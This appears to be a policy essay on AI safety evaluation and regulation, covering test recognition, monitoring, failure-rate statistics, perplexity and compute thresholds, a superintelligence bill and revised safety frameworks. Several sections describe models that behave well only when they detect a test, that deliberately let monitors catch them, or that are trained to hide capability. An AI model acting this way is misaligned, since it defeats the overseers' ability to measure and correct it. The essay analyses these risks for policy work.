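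Technology had changed the second condition. The driving schedule dates from the 1970s, when engines had few electronics and could react to a test only crudely, for example through a temperature-sensitive switch. Software made engines far more responsive to test conditions. The limit on nitrogen oxides was as sensible as before, but the laboratory test had become a less reliable proxy for emissions on the road.

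Testing used cars would not have been enough to reveal this. US carmakers already had to retest some customers' cars, but they used the same laboratory schedule, so the cars passed again. Regulators had known about the problem since at least 1998, when seven makers of heavy diesel engines settled US claims that their software had raised emissions on the highway. Road tests for trucks followed, but there was no equivalent for cars.

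In The Regulatory Review, Coglianese separates fraud from "teaching to the test", in which a firm obeys the letter of a standard in whatever way suits it best and loses sight of the purpose. European diesels show how large the second problem can be. A 2014 review by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that 15 modern diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the EU limit on the road. Some makers reduced their emission controls in cold weather and said this was necessary to protect the engine. A road test can detect the extra pollution whatever the reason for it, without settling whether such a design is a defeat device, which courts can argue about for years.

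### What an AI evaluation samples

In a safety evaluation, evaluators give a model questions or tasks and grade what it does. These are a tiny sample of what people might ask. The result also depends on the model's instructions, the tools it can use and how long it may work. Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer once and a dangerous one the next time.

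*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites research in which minor rewording of harmful requests made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying in 5 to 20 percent of cases. A developer that tested only one wording of each request could therefore unintentionally report a misleadingly good score.

Some evaluations measure ability, such as whether a model can break into a computer network, and others measure conduct, such as whether it will do so when nobody has asked. A reassuring result is ambiguous in both cases. A model that fails a hacking task may lack the skill, or the testers may have failed to elicit it. A model that behaves well in tests may behave well everywhere or only in tests.

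The second doubt has become more serious. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says its newer models can often detect when someone is testing them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news aggregator's summary of an article in The Decoder. The summary advises test builders to make the data and the responses from software tools realistic, since inconsistencies can reveal the test.

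### A cheating company and a model that behaves differently

Volkswagen's staff put the software in the cars on purpose. An AI developer could cheat in much the same way, by training a model on the test questions or by submitting a safer version than the one it sells. But during ordinary training, a model can also learn to recognise tests without the developer intending it. The developer may then honestly report a good result and still be wrong about how safe the model is.

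Fines and prosecutions deter companies from cheating, and secret questions make it harder for them to prepare a model for a test. Neither helps much if the developer is honest and the model recognises the general style of a test, because there is no cheating to deter and a new question in the same style gives the model the same clues. Evaluators then need more realistic tests or evidence from ordinary use.

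A model might suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would otherwise, so recognition alone doesn't prove that the test is worthless. To find out whether suspicion changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to compare cases where it suspects a test with cases where it doesn't. Cases without suspicion become rarer as models get better at spotting tests.

The closest AI equivalent of a road test is monitoring in use. Developers commonly have one AI model review what another does as it works, including the commands it gives to other software and the text in which it reasons about its next step. The reviewing model can block an action before it causes harm. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats such oversight as increasingly important because developers still can't promise that their agents will do what they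 should. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that make monitoring possible in AISI's tests of new models and found that many are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

A portable exhaust analyser has a big advantage over a monitor that reads an AI model's reasoning. The analyser measures the gas directly, so the car's software can't change the reading without changing the emissions. The monitor relies on the model to reason in text and to write down what actually drives its actions. Nitrogen oxides are also easier to define than harm. Whether an agent's action was harmful can depend on what its user wanted, so someone still has to judge the action even when the record is complete.

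### Certifying a failure rate

Levy and Perl argue that AI laws require risk to be acceptable without giving a number for it or a technical method for checking it. Their model is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control must fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs over which it applies. A statistical test would then estimate whether the system stays below that probability. They want to keep the authority's decision, which is a judgement about values, separate from the engineering.

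The test, called RoMA, works on systems that sort inputs into categories. It proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Take one input, such as a photograph of a road, and make many random small changes to it within a set limit.
2. Run each version through the system and record the highest confidence that it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a bell curve, and rescale them if they don't.
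4. Use the curve to calculate how often a random change would push a wrong answer's confidence over a chosen threshold.

A broader version repeats this for many inputs in a category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error. Neither version requires access to the system's inner workings. Researchers could compare RoMA with an exact count on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 artificial neurons. The results differed by less than 1 percent. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours and could not finish within a day on slightly larger networks.

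That is encouraging, but good average accuracy doesn't establish that the method can estimate a one-in-a-billion risk. The rarest failures lie at the far end of the curve, where there are the fewest observations to show whether the curve fits. Engineers take a similar risk when they use 10,000 hours of test data to project the strength of plastic pipe at 100,000 hours. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the bell-curve assumption doesn't hold everywhere, for example when language models are given text with randomly altered characters. The test also covers only random failures, and not deliberate attempts to get past the safeguards, which are a main concern of AI safety commitments.

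### What a clean record can support

Counting failures is a simpler approach that needs no bell curve. Suppose that a model fails with probability p in each trial. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is

(1 − p)^n

The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent. For small p, the answer is about

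p ≈ 3/n

So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent, and three million support a claim that it is below one in a million. A single failure in 300 trials would raise the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent. To support the aviation figure, testers would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, although they could shorten the calendar time by running many copies at once.

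Even a limit of one failure per million relevant requests may be too loose for a popular product. A model that received 100 million such requests a day could fail 100 times a day and still be within the limit.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If testers write ten versions of each of 30 requests, they have 300 trials. But if all ten versions of a request tend to succeed or fail together, the 300 trials provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, which support a limit of only about 10 percent.

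Trials must also represent real use, and this is where recognition does its damage. Take a model that fails 2 percent of the time in use but never fails when it recognises a test. The chance that it passes 300 trials without a failure depends on how often it recognises them:

| Share of tests the model recognises | Failure rate seen in tests | Chance of a clean record in 300 trials |
|---:|---:|---:|
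| 0% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 94% |

In every row the true rate is twice the limit that a clean record would support. More trials would eventually expose the model if it failed to recognise some of the tests, but not if it recognised all of them.

### When the evidence expires

A commitment might read: "We will not release a model that fails in more than one in a million relevant requests." This is a performance standard, and its wording would suit a chat model, an agent or a design nobody has invented yet, but the evidence for compliance is tied to one model in one setting.

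A model update changes the weights, so three million clean trials of the old version don't establish a limit on the new version's failure rate. The old results may still be informative if the change is small in the ways that matter, but that has to be shown separately, because the 3/n formula doesn't measure it. Repeating the trials may be practical for short answers. If each trial is an hour of work by an agent, three million trials take about 12 days on 10,000 parallel copies. The harder part is probably inventing millions of different realistic tasks and grading the results.

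A new deployment surface can undo the evidence even if the weights stay the same. Suppose that a company has tested a model thoroughly as a chat product and then gives it tools, and that 10 percent of its use moves to the new product. The chat trials say nothing about failures there. As far as the statistics go, the most that anyone can say about the overall failure rate is

0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.1

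The limit supported by the tests has risen from one in a million to one in ten. Nobody would expect the agent to fail every time, but that expectation would now rest on judgement instead of the tests.

The developer may not even know about the new use. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a supply chain in which one company trains a model, others adapt it, and a bank or some other firm uses it. The first company knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and the bank may not know about those weaknesses. An agent's behavior may also drift from what anyone tested, even without an update, because it adapts its plans to new information and can bring in other AI systems to help.

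A durable performance standard therefore needs a rule about when its evidence expires. US gas pipeline regulations, for example, require an operator to reconsider a line's pressure when enough houses are built near it. For AI, the triggers for reassessment could include new model weights, new tools and new groups of users. This list is itself prescriptive and will need amending as people find new ways to deploy models, but the performance limit can stay the same.

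### Perplexity as a speed limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measurement that avoids many of these difficulties because it doesn't depend on how a model behaves. Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and training strengthens whatever scores well. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text after pretraining.

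The model reads a text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each possible next one. If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Lower is better, and perfect prediction would give 1. Because loss and perplexity rise and fall together, a limit on one is also a limit on the other.

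Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the case for measuring perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most other AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a specified milestone. According to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI's published scores start at about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 and fall below 0.8 for its latest models. These must be losses, since perplexity can't be less than 1. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 and below about 2.2 for the latest models.

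Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea a week later in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits that could loosen as safety methods improve, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The proposal resembles the capability thresholds in company policies, but it uses one general measure, while those policies name particular dangers.

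### Kaplan's objections

Anthropic, a rival developer, replied within days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

First, loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

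Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily evade the limit by training a model so that its loss looks worse while its abilities stay the same. As a rough illustration, suppose a developer trains a model to assign a probability of one in a billion to the correct token in 1% of cases. Each of those tokens adds about 20.7 to the total loss, so the average rises by about 0.2. Assuming natural logarithms, that is as large as the improvement from GPT-3.5 to OpenAI's newest models, yet the model predicts everything else as well as before.

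An auditor would probably notice anything so crude. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an even cruder example, a model that never outputs the letter Z and therefore has infinite perplexity. They expect subtler versions, and suggest that auditors read the training code and data and briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden ability. Auditors would have to look for different tricks than in most safety tests, because a cap on ability gives companies an incentive to make a model look less capable than it is, rather than better.

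The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models departing from people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this stage, and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also cites Anthropic's reply that developers could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Larsen and his co-authors share this worry because a company that had saved up such methods could advance very quickly once the limit was relaxed.

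### Would the limit outlast a change in training?

Developers have already changed how they train models once, and a limit based only on perplexity would have worked poorly through that change. Early in 2025, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that lawmakers assumed progress would come from larger pretraining, just as companies were turning to models that spend longer reasoning about each answer. OpenAI's figures support this warning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have permitted nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period. Pretraining has improved rapidly again since GPT-5.3, so the same limit would now restrict new models.

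Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress would continue under a cap. The study used reasoning models whose weights anyone can download and an index that combines many capability tests. Among models with the same perplexity, the index rose 52 percent as fast as it did for the best open models overall, with a 95 percent range of 35 to 75 percent. If the result carries over to the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown could well be smaller, because companies would put more effort into everything a real cap didn't cover.

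Other changes would affect the measurement itself. Companies divide text into tokens in different ways. If a model's total loss on a passage is 80, its average loss per token is 0.8 when the passage is divided into 100 tokens and 1.0 when it is divided into 80, even if the model predicts the passage equally well. Regulators could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily assemble a shared set of texts for all companies. It is less clear what regulators should do about a model that learns by predicting several tokens at once or by filling in gaps. The company might have a good technical reason for the change, but its perplexity might no longer be comparable with anyone else's.

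The limit still has some value. Larsen and colleagues favour adopting one because it would slow development somewhat and give companies a standard to improve. Pachocki proposed "other measurements" alongside perplexity and listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties. A permanent perplexity cap would need regular revision to keep up with the methods it leaves out.

Loss also measures a model's ability rather than the harm it does. Nitrogen oxides damage people's lungs, but a model that predicts text well may do no damage. The cap would treat two models with the same loss alike, even if one was closely supervised and the other was run recklessly, and it could miss a weaker model trained specifically to attack computer networks. The score also doesn't show which abilities a model has. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted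 which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. In Pachocki's proposal, the protection comes from requiring developers to reach a monitoring milestone before they go further, and that milestone still needs a definition and a test.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is much more closely tied to the harm than loss is. But a model can distort this measurement much more easily, because if it recognises the test, it can deliberately let the monitor catch it.

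## AI rules tied to training compute or to listed technical traits

Lawmakers wanted rules that would apply from the start of a large training run, so several based them on training compute, which the developer knows in advance. No one can measure a model's perplexity or its ability to evade a monitor until there is a model to test. The European Union and California both use training compute to decide which models or companies their AI laws cover.

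A developer can estimate the number from its plans. For most language models, a simple approximation works:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the individual weights. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about

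6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so the presumption would apply to this model. The US executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models above 10^26 operations, so the requirement would not have applied to this one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

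An outsider can check the estimate against the hardware. If a company ran 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, at 40 percent of their top speed, this training run would take about 52 days. A tenth of the compute would take about 5 days, so a developer that reported that amount would have to explain how it used the chips for the other 47.

Regulating models by their dangerous abilities instead of their size has two problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that these abilities tend to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. A law that applied only to models with known dangers would also give developers a reason not to look for any. A compute threshold avoids this second problem because a company can't reduce the number of operations used in training by skipping tests.

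California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above that threshold are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most of the bill's supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the generation of models after GPT-4.

### When better methods need less compute

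Suppose better methods let a developer match the example model's ability with a third of the compute. Training then takes 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the compute thresholds in both the EU presumption and the old US order, though the new model is presumably just as dangerous.

This could happen within about a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* brings together three estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given performance. One comes from Epoch AI, a research group, another from Gundlach and colleagues, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If the improvement is steady, they imply the following:

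| Estimate | Time until a third of the compute is enough | Time until a tenth is enough |
|---|---:|---:|
| Epoch AI: halves every 8 months | 13 months | 27 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues: 3 times less a year | 12 months | 25 months |
| Amodei: about 4 times less a year | 10 months | 20 months |

At these rates, an ability that took 10^26 operations when the US order appeared would have taken 10^25 by some time between mid-2025 and early 2026.

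The average rates may not apply to runs of every size, because many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers, in which a technique makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. Small developers may therefore catch up more slowly than the table suggests. This does little to preserve the thresholds, though, because the EU set its threshold at 10^25 operations, a scale at which such methods can help much more.

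More recent evidence comes from the pretraining losses that OpenAI published in November 2026 for 13 models, all scored on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

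Regulators can't tell from a falling loss how much of the gain came from better methods and how much from more compute, and a compute threshold doesn't capture gains from better methods. The forum commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had to spare. On that account, the sudden drop came from both better methods and more compute, and a regulator counting operations would have noticed part of it. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts this. OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

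Mowshowitz also quotes a METR employee who considers perplexity a much better basis for limits than compute, because much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A law based on perplexity would account for those gains. But applying it would mean waiting for a test result or relying on a forecast, and companies are more reluctant to share perplexity scores than compute figures. Pachocki writes that OpenAI hesitated before publishing its scores because they show competitors where it stands.

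### Ability from outside pretraining

When legislators first proposed compute thresholds, pretraining took about 99 percent of a model's training compute. In September 2024, the month of the SB 1047 veto, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan report industry estimates that training after pretraining had grown to 10 to 20 percent of the total by 2025, and many observers expected the share to rise.

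Those percentages understate the change in ability. Lorica notes that much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, which had about the same pretraining loss, came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning took off. A separate Epoch AI analysis, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), tested four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by reasoning models.

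A law can include reinforcement learning operations in a model's compute total, and sometimes their inclusion determines whether the law applies. If pretraining takes 9 × 10^24 operations and later training makes up 15 percent of the total, the total is about 1.06 × 10^25, just over the EU threshold. But all operations count equally toward the total. If an operation spent on reinforcement learning adds more ability than one spent on pretraining, two models with the same total can differ widely in what they can do.

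Reasoning models also perform better when they spend more compute on a question. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the example model needs about 4 × 10^14 operations for a 1,000-token answer and about a hundred times as many if it first generates 100,000 tokens of reasoning. Its training compute is the same in both cases. A developer can also run many small models in parallel on different parts of a task, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that hundreds of small models are safer than one large one.

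Lawmakers could also count the compute a model uses to answer users, but then the rule would treat popular models as dangerous. Even a homework helper would eventually cross any threshold if it were widely used. If the example model gave a billion 1,000-token answers a day, it would use as much compute on answers in 45 days as it did on its whole training.

The last route is to train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique known as distillation. Suppose that a company trains a model with 20 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens of text, all written by the 200-billion-parameter model. There are at least three ways to count the compute:

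| What counts as training compute | Total (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---:|---|
| Training the small model | 6 × 10^23 | No |
| Training it and generating its text | 2.6 × 10^24 | No |
| Both, plus training the large model | 2.06 × 10^25 | Yes |

The first figure leaves out most of the work behind the small model's ability. The last seems too high if the small model learned only a little from the large one. Similar problems come up when a training run fails and has to restart, or when an experiment uses a lot of compute and adds nothing.

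Ball and Ramakrishnan raise a harder case, in which an AI model covered by the law discovers a much more efficient architecture and its developer uses that architecture for a new model that needs little compute. If the new model counts as covered because of its origin, the same logic could extend to whatever that model helps to invent. They think lawmakers could answer such questions, but doubt that different states would answer them the same way. Companies would also have an incentive to choose whichever counting method kept them below the threshold.

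### How the EU and California count now

The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to interpret the Act, count the compute used for everything intended to make a model more capable before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, as in the second row of the table. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result as a new model, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, that threshold is 6 × 10^24 operations, far more than a typical fine-tuning run would use.

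The EU threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will do so, but may seek an exemption by arguing that this particular model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold based on its size, number of users, test results and similar evidence. It can therefore still designate an efficient model trained with 6 × 10^24 operations, but only if officials notice the model and build a case.

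California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes. Unlike the EU's recitals, the Act does not mention synthetic data. Its most demanding duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

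Both laws include a way to update the compute threshold, but neither adjusts it automatically. The Commission can change the EU threshold or add other indicators without new legislation when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European procedure is probably faster.

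### Up or down

Whether a compute threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. If it is meant to cover models with a certain level of ability, it should fall as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient each year, the EU threshold would have to drop from 10^25 to about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The law would then cover more and more developers, including some that could barely afford to comply. If the threshold is meant to cover only the most advanced models, it should rise as the largest training runs grow.

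A fixed compute threshold can thus be too high to cover some dangerous models and too low to exclude ordinary ones. SB 1047's critics mainly worried that cheaper computing would eventually bring ordinary models under the bill, so its sponsor added a second condition, that training must have cost at least $100 million. This would have exempted more small developers, but also made it easier for an efficient, dangerous model to fall outside the bill. Raising the EU threshold to 10^26 would have the same drawback.

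Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to decide first what a threshold should achieve. They also want a way to replace the metric, as well as change the number. The EU's power to add indicators comes close to this. Changing only the number of operations would not solve most of the problems with distillation and longer reasoning.

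### A threshold as a filter

The best defence of compute thresholds is that they determine only which developers must do the testing, planning and reporting that the rest of the law requires, not how to make a model safe. Such a filter can be fairly crude if a mistake means some extra paperwork for a harmless model, and the most advanced developers will probably exceed any threshold a legislature sets today. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept the use of a proxy, which they note is common in law, and object only to the choice of compute.

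Still, if a compute threshold misses a developer, that developer escapes every duty tied to the threshold, however well designed those duties are. US pressure-test rules for oil pipelines have the same weakness because they apply only to steel pipe. Compute thresholds are more likely to go wrong, because a more efficient training method can stay secret for years, while a change of pipe material is easy to see.

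How much this matters depends on whether the duties apply to the company or to each model. A law can require a company that has trained one model above the threshold to manage the risks of all its models, including small ones. If the duties apply to each model separately, the small ones may not be covered.

### Covering the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan explore the idea of regulating AI at the level of the company. Their sample law covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten US firms are at the frontier of the technology. Ball joined the White House science office soon after they wrote the paper.

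Their precedent is finance. Regulators approve new drugs one at a time, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't change after it leaves the factory. Banks, by contrast, offer many products that change quickly, and a failure in a bank's own procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. US law therefore regulates many banks as institutions. AI developers resemble banks more than drug companies in this respect.

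This approach can avoid the need to define a new model, which is difficult because developers constantly adjust and combine existing ones. Instead of making disclosures for every new model, a covered company could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and separately before any major decision. The law could also address risks that don't belong to any one model, such as the theft of a valuable training method or sabotage by an employee. Lawmakers would still have to decide what to require of covered companies, which could range from publishing information to accepting supervision as strict as a nuclear plant's.

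A company might try to stay under the $1 billion threshold by splitting its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that banking and labour law already have tests for companies under common control, and that with so few firms, such a split would be easy to notice. If dangerous abilities spread to many small developers, however, entity-based rules would miss much of the danger, and Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer to this problem.

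Spending is also a proxy, and better methods can make it less accurate, since a company that needs a third of the compute for the same model may also spend much less. But this error is likely to grow more slowly than the error in a compute threshold, because the largest developers tend to spend their savings on the next model. Accountants already check company spending, and legislators can follow the figures without understanding reinforcement learning. The definition of advanced AI research would still need some care, since the sample text mentions "deep neural networks or comparable machine learning architectures" and a future method might not be comparable.

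California's law combines the two approaches, using compute to identify frontier developers and revenue to identify the large ones among them. Ball and Ramakrishnan had described such combinations as a sensible intermediate step. But the law does not cover a rich company that never trains a model above 10^26 operations, or any developer that relies entirely on more efficient methods.

### The list of "precursor" traits

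A US bill from September 2026 would instead ban AI systems with particular traits. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set safety rules. The announcement from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from building machines that humans cannot control.

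*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty".

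According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical article in a libertarian magazine, the bill would prohibit anyone from developing, owning, funding or using a system with even one precursor to superintelligence. It defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers.

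These traits should survive changes in training methods better than a compute threshold, because a model that can automate AI research is dangerous for the same reason whether its ability came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a method nobody has invented yet. Some developers also recognise the danger that the first trait describes. Kaplan writes that, given the uncertainty about how to align AI, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight." Recursive self-improvement means AI that designs better AI, which then does the same. But Kaplan's concern is the lack of oversight, while the bill would prohibit the capacity itself.

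Reason's main criticism is that the ban would apply immediately. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said current models could hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI. By their own description, the leading models already have two of the forbidden traits. The sponsors see this as evidence of urgency and want a pause anyway, while a critic would say the ban makes today's developers criminals because of what a later system might do. Reason adds that the penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

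The vagueness of the traits is a more lasting problem. A good programming tool accelerates AI research, and the bill, as Reason describes it, doesn't define how much acceleration counts as "greatly" accelerating it. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI used in research. According to Reason, people could dispute whether a doubling meets the "greatly" standard, but the word "automate" has no such qualification. The new agency might supply definitions and tests, but it would then have to keep them current, much as the offshore regulator has to keep deciding which technologies are the safest available.

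Ball and Ramakrishnan's point about incentives also applies here, where the penalties include prison. A company that tests for a forbidden trait may produce evidence against itself. The penalty for recklessness could help offset this incentive not to test if courts treated a refusal to test as reckless.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that several employees of AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, have endorsed the bill, but gives it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement that might attract some Republican votes. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the original bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and doesn't define it.

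## How clauses in AI developers' safety frameworks fared when revised

AI developers have been revising their safety frameworks. Anthropic (2023) adopted the first, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and the ninth version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July 2026. OpenAI (2023) followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which it replaced in April 2025 with the current *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page lists four versions of its framework, dated from May 2024 to April 2026.

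### Telling an obsolete clause from a weakened one

One can tell whether a developer changed a clause because it was obsolete by applying the old wording to a current model. The clause is obsolete if the developer could follow it exactly and still release something dangerous, or if nobody could tell whether the developer had complied. If the old wording would still protect people and the new wording requires less, the developer has weakened the clause. That can be reasonable, for instance if research shows that a threshold was needlessly low.

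The table compares early and current wording. Most rows concern Anthropic, which explains many of its changes in a changelog.

| Clause | Form | Early wording | Current wording | Developer's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: when to test | Prescriptive, now management-based | After each fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Risk Report every three to six months, plus analysis of significantly more capable models | Quarterly tests were rushed; no specific reason for dropping the multiple |
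| Anthropic: what to test | Prescriptive, now management-based | Pass half of a set of tasks, with five examples | Whatever evidence the risk assessment needs | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| Anthropic: weapons | Performance | Model substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse | Model significantly helps people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Specific thresholds allow better-targeted safeguards |
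| Anthropic: AI research | Performance | Model can do an entry-level researcher's job (2025) | Models can replace all its researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | To catch the onset of rapid self-improvement |
| Anthropic: security | Prescriptive and performance | Listed controls; non-state attackers unlikely to steal weights | Maintain or improve existing protections | Lists are rigid; one company can't meet the highest levels alone |
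| Anthropic: misuse safeguards | Performance | Expert testers fail to get dangerous help | Filters at least as robust as its first ones, among other measures | Flexibility as knowledge improves |
| Anthropic: pausing | Prescriptive | Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Delay in two scenarios that depend on competitors | A lone pause could leave less careful developers in front |
| Anthropic: internal use | Prescriptive, now partly management-based | Keep and monitor logs for at least 30 days | Log all critical AI development; report on riskier internal models | No specific reason |
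| Anthropic: overall risk | General duty | Keep risk below acceptable levels (2024) | Explain why the benefits justify the risks | Total risk depends on every developer |
| OpenAI: persuasion | Performance | Track it as a severe danger | No longer tracked | It doesn't fit the new criteria |
| OpenAI: release | Performance | Release only if risk after safeguards is "medium" or lower | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise risk; rivals' conduct may change the requirements | Clearer requirements, and a changing risk landscape |
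| DeepMind: dangers covered | Performance | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI research | Also misalignment and manipulation | To stay ahead of emerging risks |

### Multiples of effective compute

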